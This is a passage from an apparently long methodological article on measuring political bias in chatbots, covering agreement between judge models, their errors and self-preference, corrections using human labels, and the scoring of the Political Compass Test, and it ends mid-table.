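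| *Clash of Languages* | Whether a model helped both sides equally | Kappa 0.20–0.61 |

Part of the spread in agreement rates comes from the number of categories. In *Framing the Narrative*, the two judges that agreed least, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout, gave identical scores to 49.4% of the answers. When the same scores are grouped as pro, neutral or anti, the two judges agree on 61.1% of the answers. Their original scores are within one point of each other on 80.8%.

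Even the three-group figure is far below Timoneda's 93.9%, so something else must differ. Timoneda's judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are much newer than Gemma 3 and Llama 4. Their task was to recognise whether a model had taken a position at all, which may be easier than deciding how far a 50-word answer leans.

Alpha was lower for answers to model-written prompts. Chalkidis says the likely reason is that hedged answers are harder to place. Those answers were also closer to neutral on average, which offers a statistical explanation. When most labels are similar, D₂ shrinks, and the same number of disagreements produces a lower alpha.

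The second explanation doesn't explain a similar drop in *Framing the Narrative*. Pairs of judges gave identical scores to 55.1–69.5% of the open-weight models' answers but only 36.1–48.0% of the closed models' answers. If the closed models' answers had clustered in the middle, identical scores should have been more common. More likely, these answers were difficult to classify, which is worrying because the closed models include the products most people use.

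The three judges in Chalkidis's study agreed least on Russia and Ukraine, with both kinds of prompt. The judges were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, chosen partly because their developers work under Chinese, European and American rules. DeepSeek differed most from the other two. A judge's political leanings may influence its labels, so a panel of judges from one country could agree more closely without being more accurate.

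Judges can also agree on where answers fall on a scale but agree less on how much those answers shift. Fu and colleagues measured how a model's comments changed when it was given information about the user. The judges' rank correlations were at least 0.91 for comments written without that information, at least 0.62 for the shift caused by a description of the user's group, and between 0.38 and 0.76 for the shift caused by a description and a stated opinion together.

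Lower agreement on shifts is to be expected, because subtracting one score from another removes what they have in common but keeps the errors of both. If both scores have reliability r and correlate with each other at c, and their spread is equal, the reliability of the difference is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

With r = 0.91 and c = 0.80, this gives 0.55. A judge good enough to rank models may therefore be too noisy to measure how each model reacts to a user.

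### When a judge misreads the rubric

*Clash of Languages* shows that a study's main result can depend on the choice of judge. It compared three judges on 2,419 pairs of opposing requests, using a version of Anthropic's even-handedness test. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2%, so the share of uneven pairs was 14.1% by one judge's ratings and 2.8% by the other's.

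Kappa between these two judges was only 0.28, but the published rates imply that they agreed on about 88% of the pairs. Both called most pairs even-handed, so they would have agreed on about 84% by chance. Reporting only the 88% would have hidden a fivefold difference in the result that mattered.

Most of the disagreement involved 258 pairs in which Gemini coded the model as helping one side more and GPT did not. The researchers read 12 of these cases and sided with Gemini in 11. In some, the model had listed the requested arguments and then rebutted each one. GPT seemed to count any substantial text as help, even if it didn't do what the user had asked. This explanation is convincing, although the researchers read only 12 cases and judged them against their own rubric.

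The third judge, Cohere's Command A, made a cruder mistake. The researchers concluded that it had applied the scale, which ran from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (unhelpful refusal), in reverse. Its scores correlated negatively with those of the other two judges, at -0.35 and -0.49, while Gemini's and GPT's scores correlated with each other at 0.73. Anyone using Command A as the only judge could have reported the most compliant models as the least compliant.

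### How judge models compare with people

Disagreement between judge models would matter less if people did no better. *Framing the Narrative* allows a direct comparison, because three members of the research team and the three judge models scored the same 200 answers:

| Comparison | Identical score | Same side | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (average of three pairs) | 54.5% | 75.9% | 0.77 |
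| Two judge models (average of three pairs) | 64.8% | 78.7% | 0.79 |
| Median of the people and median of the judges | 64.0% | 80.5% | 0.85 |

The judge models agreed with one another slightly more than the people did. The judges' median was also close to the people's median, with 95% of the scores within one point. Medians are steadier than single coders, so the last row is not quite comparable with the other two, but individual judges' scores still correlated with the human median at 0.79 to 0.87. On this evidence, judge models place short political answers about as consistently as people who know the codebook well.

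The human coders differed mainly on the same kind of answer that is hard for the models to score. One coder used the middle of the scale much more often than the other two, apparently for answers that hedged or declined to take a clear position. Two English-speaking raters in *Clash of Languages* reached a kappa of 0.60, so moderate agreement between people on political texts is not unusual.

All 200 answers in the comparison with human coders came from open-weight models, however. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the judges match people on the closed models' answers, where the judges agreed with each other much less.

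Timoneda had one person code 700 classifications. The person's codes correlated with the judges' at 0.74, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.71. The two model judges' stance scores correlated with each other at 0.923 across the full set of answers, so the models were closer to each other than to the person. The person may have been inconsistent, or the models may have shared a way of reading the answers that a person would not accept. A second human coder could help decide between these explanations. If two careful people agreed with each other but not with the models, that would suggest that the models shared an error.

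### Errors that judges share

If two coders disagree about an answer and only one label can be right, at least one of them has made a mistake. Gemma 3 and Llama 4 disagreed on 50.6% of the answers, so their average error rate must be at least 25.3%. High agreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, because two judges that always make the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

If a panel of three judge models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If they all fail on the same answers, the vote is still right only 90% of the time. Judge models are trained on similar texts and given the same rubric, so it would be rash to assume their errors are independent.

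It is useful to test the judges on answers whose position is already known. Khetan and Khetan (2026) did this in *PoliticsBench*, where models role-play political conflicts. The judges, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rate each answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority. A formula turns the ratings into a score from -100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges' quadratic-weighted kappas ranged from about 0.84 to 0.91.

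Khetan and Khetan then had the judges score three control answers. A clearly left-wing answer averaged +50.1, a clearly right-wing one -62.3 and a balanced one +15.5. The judges could tell the three apart, but they placed the balanced answer well to the left of zero and agreed closely on its score, with a standard deviation of only 1.59. Khetan and Khetan had picked judges from different parts of the spectrum so that their leanings might offset one another, but the scores for the balanced answer were too similar for averaging to help.

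Khetan and Khetan attribute the result to the judges, but their formula may be just as much to blame. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one. A balanced answer will usually be nuanced and not very certain. Suppose a judge gives it 18 for nuance, 4 for certainty and a neutral 10 for each of the other eight traits. The formula subtracts 10 from each rating and multiplies the results by weights of 0.875 and -1:

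(18 − 10) × 0.875 + (4 − 10) × (−1) = 7 + 6 = 13

Even a perfectly impartial judge would score the answer +13, close to the control's +15.5, although the answer favours no left-wing value.

Nuance and certainty also affect the comparison between models. In the trait-by-trait results, Claude scored +27.6 and Grok -17.8, a gap of 45.4 points. These two traits account for 14.5 of those points, so almost a third of the apparent ideological distance reflects how confident the two models' answers were. Gemini scored +14.2, which looks left-wing compared with zero but is slightly to the right of the balanced control.

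There was only one control answer of each kind, so +15.5 is only a rough estimate of where balance lies on this scale. Still, these few known answers revealed a problem that the kappas could not. As a further check for future work, Khetan and Khetan suggest swapping the ends of the scale so that left becomes negative. If the judges then placed a balanced answer on the other political side, they would be responding to the numbers more than to the politics.

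### Judges that score their own answers

Developers often use models from the same family to write and to judge answers. A judge may prefer texts that resemble its own, or fail to notice a slant that it shares. The three judges in *Clash of Languages* were also among the models being tested, which allowed the researchers to look for this. They took the pairs written by each judge and compared its own rating with the average of the other two:

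| Judge | Its rating of its own pairs, compared with the other judges | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 12.9 points more even-handed | 9.9 to 16.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.2 points more even-handed | -2.0 to 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5 points less even-handed | -1.4 to 0.0 |

The researchers chose Gemini as the judge for the main study and rejected Command A. Gemini ranked its own texts first among the 11 models, rating 99.6% of the pairs even-handed. In the table, the other two judges rated those texts just as favourably, so the result doesn't appear to come from Gemini favouring its own writing.

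General leniency, rather than self-preference, may explain part of Command A's 12.9 points. A judge that is lenient with every model would also rate its own texts more favourably than stricter judges do. General leniency is plausible here because Command A agreed much more with the lenient GPT-5.4 mini (kappa 0.61) than with the stricter Gemini (0.20). Isolating self-preference would require subtracting the gap for other models' texts from the gap for Command A's own. If Command A were also 10 points more lenient than the other judges on other models' texts, for example, only 2.9 points would remain.

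Studies often use some of the models they test as judges. Both of Timoneda's judges were among the six systems in that study, and all three judges in *Framing the Narrative* were among its ten models. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge the conflict for Claude, but their list of tested models also includes Grok 4.1. Chalkidis avoided the problem by choosing judges from developers whose models were not tested.

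When overlap is unavoidable, researchers can repeat the analysis with other judges. Timoneda recalculated every result with each judge alone. The main findings on refusals and on adapting to the user kept their direction and statistical significance, and only three other results changed. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 further on small sets of slanted texts, such as right-leaning answers about economics, and found that its answers on unrelated topics shifted in the same direction. Their main judge was also GPT-4.1, which gave them a stronger reason to check. They rescored the answers with judges from three other providers, added tests that needed no judge, and report that the effect persisted. Some of the added tests used forced choices, whose weaknesses are unlikely to produce the same error as a biased coder.

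A judge may also react to who is involved rather than to what the answer says. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a study of international conflicts. Models were given pairs of scenarios that were identical except that two countries had swapped roles as aggressor and target. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored how unequally a model had treated the two versions. If the judge favoured one of the countries, its scores might reflect its own bias rather than the model's.

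Abboud and colleagues hid the country names in a subset of the prompts and answers and had the judge, Claude, score them again. Claude also scored each pair in both orders, because judges can prefer whichever text comes first. A second judge, GLM-4.7, rescored every pair, and two people coded 50 pairs without seeing the models' scores. Hiding the names changed the scores only slightly, and both judges' scores supported the main conclusions.

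Masking country names works because the names are separate from the conduct being judged. On a left-right scale, a researcher can't mask the position because that is what the coder has to identify. The researcher can still remove the chatbot's name or a reference to a party and check whether the label changes.

### How errors reach the headline

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which exactly half are left-wing and half right-wing. A judge model labels 95% of the left-wing answers and 85% of the right-wing ones correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, which most readers would find reassuring. The results are as follows:

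| True position | Labelled left | Labelled right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 left-wing answers | 475 | 25 |
| 500 right-wing answers | 75 | 425 |
| Total | 550 | 450 |

Because the coders' errors are more common on one side, the chatbot appears to lean left by 55 to 45 when it doesn't lean at all. Readers need to know the accuracy for each side, so reporting only the overall accuracy isn't enough.

The true share can be recovered if the error rates are known. Let p be the true share of left-wing answers, a the share of these that the judge labels correctly, and b the share of right-wing answers it labels correctly. The observed share q consists of the left-wing answers labelled correctly and the right-wing ones labelled wrongly:

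q = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, this is (0.55 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 0.5, the true value.

Equal error rates on both sides also distort the results, by pulling them towards 50%. If the judge labels 90% of the answers on each side correctly (a = b = 0.90) and 80% of the answers are truly left-wing, it reports 74%. These errors multiply the difference between two chatbots by a + b − 1, here 0.80, which shrinks the difference but does not reverse it. A ranking of chatbots is therefore safer than the individual percentages, provided the judge has the same error rates for all of them.

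The correction fails when that condition doesn't hold. Imagine that a second chatbot is also perfectly balanced but hedges its right-wing answers, so the judge labels only 70% of them correctly. The observed left-wing share is then 62.5%. A researcher who uses the error rates from the first chatbot would calculate (0.625 − 0.15) / 0.80 ≈ 0.59 and still report a lean to the left. The judges in *Framing the Narrative* agreed much less on closed models than on open-weight ones, so applying one group's error rates to the other would be risky.

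Small validation samples also make the corrected share uncertain. If the estimate of 85% comes from 100 right-wing answers, its 95% interval runs from about 78% to 92%, so the corrected share could be anywhere from 45% to 54%. The uncertainty grows as a + b approaches 1, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. When a + b equals 1, the labels contain no information about the true position, so no correction is possible. Errors by the human coders also carry over, because the formula treats their labels as the truth.

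Most chatbots give many balanced answers, and mislabeling these can matter more than confusing left with right. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are balanced, 10 are left-wing and 10 are right-wing. The judge labels all the one-sided answers correctly but labels 15% of the balanced ones as left and 5% as right. The totals are then 22 left-wing and 14 right-wing answers, so the chatbot seems to lean left when it doesn't, and seems to take sides almost twice as often as it does. Researchers can apply the same correction to three categories, but they have to estimate six error rates instead of two.

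Some statistics depend more on the judge than others. In *Framing the Narrative*, all 20 average effects of loaded terms and premises were positive and statistically significant with any of the three judges, and they differed from the panel's result by only 0.09 points on average. The share of answer pairs that changed sides varied much more. For the open-weight models' free-text answers to loaded terms, it was 7.8% with Command A as the only judge, 8.4% with Gemma 3 and 20.5% with Llama 4 Scout.

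If a judge scores every answer half a point too high, the error cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from another. But it can move many answers across the midpoint, and a count of reversals depends on which side of the midpoint each answer falls.

How a study handles disagreements between coders can also affect its result. *Framing the Narrative* uses the median of the three judges, Chalkidis takes a majority vote, and Fu and colleagues use the mean. Timoneda drops the answers on which the two judges disagree, which removes difficult cases. For strongly conservative users who asked about abortion, this left 139 of Claude's 150 answers, of which 48 (35%) took a position. That share would have been 32% if all 11 dropped answers had been refusals and 39% if all had taken a position. The exclusions therefore don't threaten the finding that Claude answered these users far more often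 than others, but readers can tell only because the number of remaining answers is available.

### Correcting results with human labels

Newer methods combine many cheap labels from a judge model with a smaller number from people. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proposed one of them in *Prediction-powered inference*. The judge labels all the answers, and people label a random sample. The estimate is

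judge's share in all answers + (people's share in the sample − judge's share in the sample)

Suppose the model judge labels 55% of 10,000 answers as left-wing. In a random sample of 500 of those answers, it also labels 55% as left-wing, while human coders label 50%. The corrected result is 0.55 + (0.50 − 0.55) = 0.50. The researcher doesn't need error rates from another study, because the sample comes from the same answers.

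The judge's labels still reduce the amount of human coding needed. With the error rates from the earlier example, the combined method would give a 95% interval of about 2.9 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 4.4 points from the 500 human labels alone. People would have to code about 1,140 answers to match that precision without the judge. A more accurate judge saves more labour, but the estimate is sound even with a poor one.

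Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It is meant for studies that go on to analyse the labels, for example with a regression of political stance on the user's party. Each answer receives a new value:

judge's label + (human label − judge's label) / probability of human coding

Answers that no person coded keep the judge's label. If left is 1 and right is 0, and people code 5% of the answers, a coded answer that the judge wrongly called left gets 1 + (0 − 1)/0.05 = −19. That value makes no sense for a single answer, but it offsets the 19 similar errors that nobody checked, so the average comes out right. People can also code a larger share of the difficult answers, as long as the researcher knows each answer's probability of being selected.

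Neither method can correct for a bad codebook. In PoliticsBench, people applying the same ten traits might also have placed a balanced answer on the left. Both methods also need human labels for each group the study compares, such as each chatbot. A random sample pooled across chatbots corrects their overall average, but the judge's scores may still be too high for one chatbot and too low for another.

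Errors by model coders can also distort the results of studies that don't test chatbots. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models. They tested 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions from the models' labels with those from human labels. The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and small models for about half. A wrong conclusion could mean finding an effect that wasn't there, missing a real one or getting its direction wrong. More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions but did not eliminate them, and wrong conclusions were most likely when effects were small.

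A researcher who tries enough combinations of judge, rubric wording and settings may find one that gives the desired result. This can also happen by accident. Baumann and colleagues found that human labels helped to prevent false findings, but that the common statistical corrections did little to reduce the overall risk of error, because they prevented false findings but caused researchers to miss more real ones.

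In the earlier example, with 200 human-coded answers instead of 500, the interval would be about 4.4 points either side of the estimate. On average, the correction would still remove the false lean of five points, but the study could easily miss a real lean of four points.

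## How category scores become a position on the scale

Once every answer has a category, a scoring rule turns the categories into numbers and adds them up. Most instruments use some version of this formula:

C = c + d₁w₁x₁ + d₂w₂x₂ + … + dₙwₙxₙ

C is the coordinate on one axis, and n is the number of items. Each x is an answer written as a number, for example from -1 for "strongly disagree" to +1 for "strongly agree". The direction d is +1 or -1, depending on which side agreement favours. The weight w determines how far the item can move the result. The constant c shifts every result by the same amount, so it affects where zero lies.

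Suppose positive numbers represent right-wing positions. Agreeing that the rich are too highly taxed is a right-wing answer, so d is +1. Agreeing that globalisation should serve humanity rather than corporations is a left-wing answer, so d is -1. A respondent who agrees with both propositions gets one positive contribution and one negative contribution.

The formula requires an answer to every item. As with refusals, the tester can count missing answers as zero or average over only the answered items. A stricter rule is to discard incomplete answer sheets, as Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, losing 187 of 2,880 planned tests. But missing answers are rarely random. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass Test (PCT) to seven models in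 14 languages. Llama 3.1 8B produced almost sixty times as many unusable answers in Russian as in English, so any rule for missing answers will affect its Russian score much more than its English one.

The tester also has to choose between scoring a model's probabilities and scoring its most likely answers. Debevc and colleagues put the probabilities directly into the formula, which works because the score of an average answer equals the average of the scores. Graham and colleagues kept only the most common answer to each item and submitted the 62 choices to the PCT website. On an axis from -10 to +10, a model might give the right-wing extreme of each item a probability of 55% and the left-wing extreme 45%. Its coordinate would be +1 using the probabilities and +10 using the most likely answers, although the model is almost undecided on every item.

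### The hidden weights of the Political Compass Test

The makers of the PCT keep its scoring rule secret, but anyone can submit answers to the website and see the resulting coordinates. Debevc and colleagues worked out the rule by submitting 372 sheets of random answers. They started with a separate unknown value for each of the 248 answer options (four for each of the 62 propositions). After fitting these values to 322 of the sheets, they predicted the coordinates of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

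This method can recover the distances between the values of an item's options but not the values themselves, because adding 1 to all four values and subtracting 1 from the constant would leave every score the same. The distances are enough to compute coordinates.

The reconstructed rule has the following structure:

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Items that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average move from one extreme answer to the other | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
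| Range of these moves | 0.75 to 1.38 | 0.36 to 0.57 |

No proposition counts towards both axes. For each axis, the number of propositions multiplied by the average move is about 20 points, which is the full length of the axis from -10 to +10.

The remaining proposition, about "predator multinationals" and monopolies, has no weight. Debevc and colleagues checked it by hand on the website and got the same coordinates whichever option they chose, so its loaded wording can't affect the score directly.

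Gurgurov and colleagues used an earlier reconstruction with 17 economic and 45 social items. This version starts from constants of 0.38 and 2.41 and divides the weighted answers by 8.0 and 19.5 to fit them to the scale. The two versions differ on only two propositions: the item without weight, which the earlier version treats as social, and an item that Debevc's team found to be economic.

With so few economic items, a handful of answers can change the result. Gemma 3 12B, a model Debevc and colleagues tested, had an economic coordinate of -2.73. On average, about 11 of its most likely answers to the 18 economic items (61%) pointed left. If three of those 11 answers switched from one extreme to the other, the coordinate would rise by about 3.3 points to +0.6, and the model would count as right-wing. Three such switches on social items would move the social coordinate by only 1.4 points.

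Most switches between disagreement and agreement are milder than that. If each item's options are symmetrical, the variance of random answers implies that a switch from "disagree" to "agree" moves the economic coordinate by roughly 0.7 points. Four such switches would move the same model just past zero.

### Random answers and constant answers

A respondent who picks options at random gets a coordinate near zero on average, but a single attempt can land well away from it. Debevc and colleagues calculate a variance of 3.91 for the economic axis and 1.54 for the social axis, which gives standard deviations of 1.98 and 1.24 points. About 95% of random answer sheets should therefore fall within 3.9 points of zero on the economic axis and 2.4 points on the social axis.

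The economic axis is noisier because it has fewer, heavier items. If n equal items share an axis of 20 points, each can move the result by 20/n. The variance of one item is proportional to the square of that move, and the variances of independent answers add up, so the total is proportional to

n × (20/n)² = 400/n

By this calculation, the economic variance should be 43/18 ≈ 2.4 times the social one. The actual ratio is about 2.5.

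One set of random answers can't show that a test has a built-in lean. *Testing the Political Compass*, an undated web page, reports the coordinates (-1.63, -0.87) for one such set and suggests that the test is made to elicit results in that quadrant, the left-libertarian one. But both coordinates are within one standard deviation of zero, and about a quarter of random answer sheets should land in that quadrant by chance.

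Real models don't answer at random. In experiments by Debevc and colleagues, total variation was similar on both axes. The economic axis has heavier weights, but the models' economic answers depended less on the prompt, which offset the effect of those weights.

Giving the same answer to everything has a more predictable effect. As explained earlier, it largely cancels out on the economic axis but not on the social one, where the items split 31 to 12. That leaves 19 social items pulling the same way, each by about half of 0.47 points:

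19 × 0.47 / 2 ≈ 4.5

Debevc and colleagues report almost the same figure for a model that always chooses the first option, "strongly disagree". They put it at about (0.0, +4.36), which would make it look strongly authoritarian.

The size of this effect is consistent with the weights, but the plus sign is probably a mistake. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues described earlier, models that switched from agreeing to disagreeing on social items mostly moved towards the libertarian end. Debevc's own team found that an introduction that made models more agreeable moved them towards the authoritarian end. If agreement is the authoritarian answer on most social items, always disagreeing should give about -4.4, a libertarian score, and always agreeing about +4.4.

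A general tendency to disagree can push a model's social coordinate in the libertarian direction, which matters for the many studies that call chatbots libertarian. Gurgurov and colleagues found that all seven of their models disagreed slightly more often than they agreed, though this may well be because of what the propositions said. A model that ignored the propositions and picked "strongly disagree" 55% of the time and "strongly agree" 45% of the time would have an average social coordinate of about -0.4. That shift is too small to explain a score of -4, but it could move a model from just above zero to the libertarian side.

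### What the centre means

At least three kinds of respondent can score near zero. One answers at random, another gives extreme answers that cancel out, and a third gives mild answers on both sides. Only the last is a moderate in the usual sense, and a reader who sees only the coordinates can't tell the three apart.

Debevc and colleagues therefore looked at the individual answers. For each proposition, they took the option that the model considered most likely and checked whether it was one of the two "strongly" options and whether it pointed in the left-libertarian direction that earlier studies had found. They call the share of answers pointing in that direction "directional agreement". A model that ignores the propositions scores 0.50.

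If the share had been computed over all the items together, a model that always gave the same answer could have reached 31/43, or 0.72, on the social axis. To make the chance level exactly 0.50, the researchers computed the share separately for items where agreement is libertarian and items where it is authoritarian, then averaged the two.

| Model | Economic items | Social items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
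| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre of the chart because its answers had no consistent direction, not because it was moderate. The larger models' lean appeared in their individual answers as well as in their totals. But about 30% of the largest Gemma's answers leaned the other way, so "left-libertarian" describes most of its answers rather than a complete set of views.

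Telling a model to answer as a centrist mainly made its answers milder. The share of "strongly" answers from Gemma 3 27B fell from 61% to 21% on economic items and from 57% to 26% on social ones. Its directional agreement hardly changed on social items (0.70 to 0.71) and fell only from 0.71 to 0.64 on economic ones. A model can therefore move closer to the centre while still favouring the same side on most issues.

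The same test raises doubts about how the PCT classifies some answers. When the researchers told the seven larger models to answer as members of the authoritarian left, 74% of the economic answers scored as left-wing, but only 48% of the social answers scored as authoritarian. In one case, the largest Gemma rejected a proposition about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. The PCT counts that as a libertarian answer, although an authoritarian socialist could easily give it. Debevc and colleagues can't tell whether the models failed to play the role or the test's categories don't fit it.

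Zero also isn't the average view of any present-day public. The propositions are old and reflect a mainly Western political setting, and a mainstream position in one country may be unusual in another. The scoring rule doesn't adjust for this.

A test could instead measure distance from a population. If μ is the average coordinate of a country's adults and σ is their standard deviation, then

z = (C − μ) / σ

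shows how unusual a chatbot's position would be in that country. Suppose a country's adults averaged -2 on the economic axis. A chatbot at -2 would then be at the national average, although the PCT chart would show it on the left. Calculating z requires a representative sample of people who have taken the test, and visitors to a website are not one.

Pew Research Center's quiz *Where do you fit in the political typology?* draws on a November 2025 survey of US adults and shows what share of them belong to each political group. A chatbot's result can therefore be compared with Americans' views, but not with those of people in other countries.

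In *why we made the political coordinates test* (2016), CelebrityTypes argues that a competing test, apparently the PCT, measures all politics from a left-libertarian baseline, while its own test uses "the actual center of Western democracies". CelebrityTypes has an interest in making this criticism because it offers a rival test. The centre it proposes also needs a definition, because Western democracies don't share a single centre. But the dispute shows that two tests can put zero in different places and give the same respondent different labels.

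### Fine-tuning on neutral text

If a coordinate measures a model's political views, training the model on text without political content shouldn't change the coordinate much. Kamal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four small models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B), or training them further on a limited set of examples.

The researchers chose four kinds of task: classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. For each task, they fine-tuned every model once on a political dataset and once on a neutral one. This produced eight new versions of each model, plus the original. They gave each version the PCT with ten prompts and eight combinations of generation settings, such as temperature, and obtained 2,693 complete tests.

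The generation settings had little effect on the scores. The choice of prompt mattered much more, as in earlier studies, and so did fine-tuning. Across the four models and four tasks, the number of significant differences from the original model was as follows:

| Training text | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Political | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

Neutral text therefore changed the scores at least as often as political text did. Kamal and colleagues consider this a reason to doubt that the PCT measures political bias in models. They found a similar pattern with a second questionnaire, 8 Values.

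However, the table counts statistically significant changes, and with dozens of tests per version, even a small shift can be significant. The counts also don't show the direction of the shifts. The table would look the same if political texts had moved models towards the side the texts favoured while neutral texts had moved them in no particular direction. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately slanted texts and found shifts in the direction of the slant. So the content of the training text can matter, even if some change occurs without political content.

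Neutral text may have an effect because fine-tuning changes how a model uses the answer options. If a model switched from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on 10% of the social items, spread evenly over both directions, its social coordinate would rise by about 0.9 points even if its politics had not changed. The same switch would largely cancel out on the economic axis, so it can't easily explain the economic shifts. Kamal and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave the cause open.

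They also write that people don't change their answers when a question is framed differently, which is too strong, because survey researchers have found many framing effects. The comparison with neutral training text is more persuasive, because few people would change their views on abortion after an afternoon of unrelated reading.

### From a number to a word

Headlines rarely give coordinates, so someone has to turn the numbers into a word. A common method is to use the sign alone: everything below zero is left-wing. Others reserve a band in the middle for centrists. These invented cut-offs show how much depends on the width of the band:

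| Economic coordinate | Sign only | Centre from -1 to +1 | Centre from -3 to +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2.7 | Left | Left | Centre |
| -0.4 | Left | Centre | Centre |
| +0.2 | Right | Centre | Centre |

If only the sign of the score counts, the models at -0.4 and +0.2 get opposite labels although they are 0.6 points apart, while the models at -2.7 and -0.4 get the same label although they are 2.3 points apart. A wide centre band removes the boundary at zero but creates two new ones where the same thing can happen.

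How often a model's label changes depends on how far its average score is from the boundary and how much its scores vary. Suppose the boundary is at 0, and a model averages -0.5 with scores that are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 16% of the tests would then place it on the right. A model averaging -3 with the same spread would practically never be placed there.

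Changing only the language can have an effect of this size. Debevc and colleagues found shifts of about 0.5 to 0.8 points between languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave the PCT to five models in English, Spanish and French. All 15 results were economically left-wing, and 14 were socially libertarian, so one model changed quadrant with the language and the other four stayed in the same one.

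Some models' positions vary much more across languages. Gurgurov and colleagues' results for Aya Expanse 8B were spread over several quadrants, with Turkish in the authoritarian right. For the 32B version, nearly all the languages were close together in the left-libertarian quadrant. A single label would describe the larger model reasonably well but not the smaller one.

The names of the quadrants also influence how a result sounds. PCT users call the lower left of the chart left-libertarian, a label that CelebrityTypes associates with Noam Chomsky and considers a fringe position in Western democracies. IDRlabs' *Political Coordinates Test* calls its corresponding quadrant "left-liberalism" or "social liberalism", and says people in it want to tax the market to pay for social benefits while upholding individual liberty. Its second axis runs from liberal to communitarian instead of from libertarian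 to authoritarian. A reader would probably find a "social liberal" chatbot much less remarkable than a "left-libertarian" one, even if both labels came from the same answers.

Another method is to name the nearest party. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* places models and parties on a common two-dimensional chart, using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists estimate where parties stand. If a model is at (x, y) and a party at (u, v), the usual distance between them is

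√[(x − u)² + (y − v)²]

Suppose a model is at (-2, -1), party A at (-3, -1) and party B at (-1, -1.4). The distances are 1.00 and 1.08, so party A is nearest. If the model moves 0.1 points to the right, the distances become 1.10 and 0.98, and party B becomes the nearest. The nearest party can also change if a party revises its programme or a new party enters the election, even if the model's answers stay the same. Publishing the model's distance from every party would show readers how close the result was.

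### Estimating item weights from answers

Adding up items assumes that they belong on the same axis and that their weights make sense. Researchers can test both assumptions. In *Spatial Models in Voting Advice Applications*, Otjes and Louwerse (2014) examined ten national voting advice applications to see whether the items on each axis form a scale and whether the resulting charts give a valid picture of how parties differ.

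Weights can also come from people's answers. Pew Research Center's *How we placed you* explains that, for one quiz, the researchers selected questions from a March 2016 survey and used logistic regression to predict whether a respondent was a Republican or a Democrat. Questions that contributed more to the prediction got larger weights. The score therefore clearly measures how closely someone's answers resemble those of each party's supporters, but only for the United States in 2016.

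Item response theory estimates the properties of the items and the positions of the respondents together. Test developers use it for exams, where it can separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of a student. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in two stages, first estimating whether a model takes a position at all and then, if it does, which side it favours.

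The probability that a model avoids item i is

P(avoid item i) = exp[αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)] / (1 + exp[αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)])

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid political statements. The parameter βᵢ is the level of θ at which a model would avoid the item half the time, and αᵢ is how sharply the item separates cautious models from outspoken ones. With αᵢ = 1, a model one unit above βᵢ avoids the item 73% of the time. With αᵢ = 2, it does so 88% of the time. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which must be a mistake because it would allow negative probabilities.)

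The second stage, a generalised partial credit model, uses only the answers that take a position. It applies the same kind of curve to each step from one answer option to the next:

P(step j on item i) = exp[αᵢ(θ − βᵢⱼ)] / (1 + exp[αᵢ(θ − βᵢⱼ)])

In this stage, θ is the model's left-right position, and the analysis estimates new values for α and β. Each step between adjacent answer categories has its own threshold βᵢⱼ, so the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" can differ from one item to another. The method can estimate a position from an incomplete set of answers without counting the missing ones as zeros, though the estimate may still be wrong if the items a model avoids are mainly those on which it leans left or right.

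Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model to be liberal or conservative in the American sense, so that they had respondents with known leanings. They gave these four versions and the two originals 105 statements about social and economic policy, 105 times each, and let the models answer freely. A judge model sorted the answers into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer". It had no neutral category, so it presumably put balanced answers under "prefer not to answer".

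| Version | Avoidance, GPT-3.5 | Avoidance, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.55% | 55.02% |
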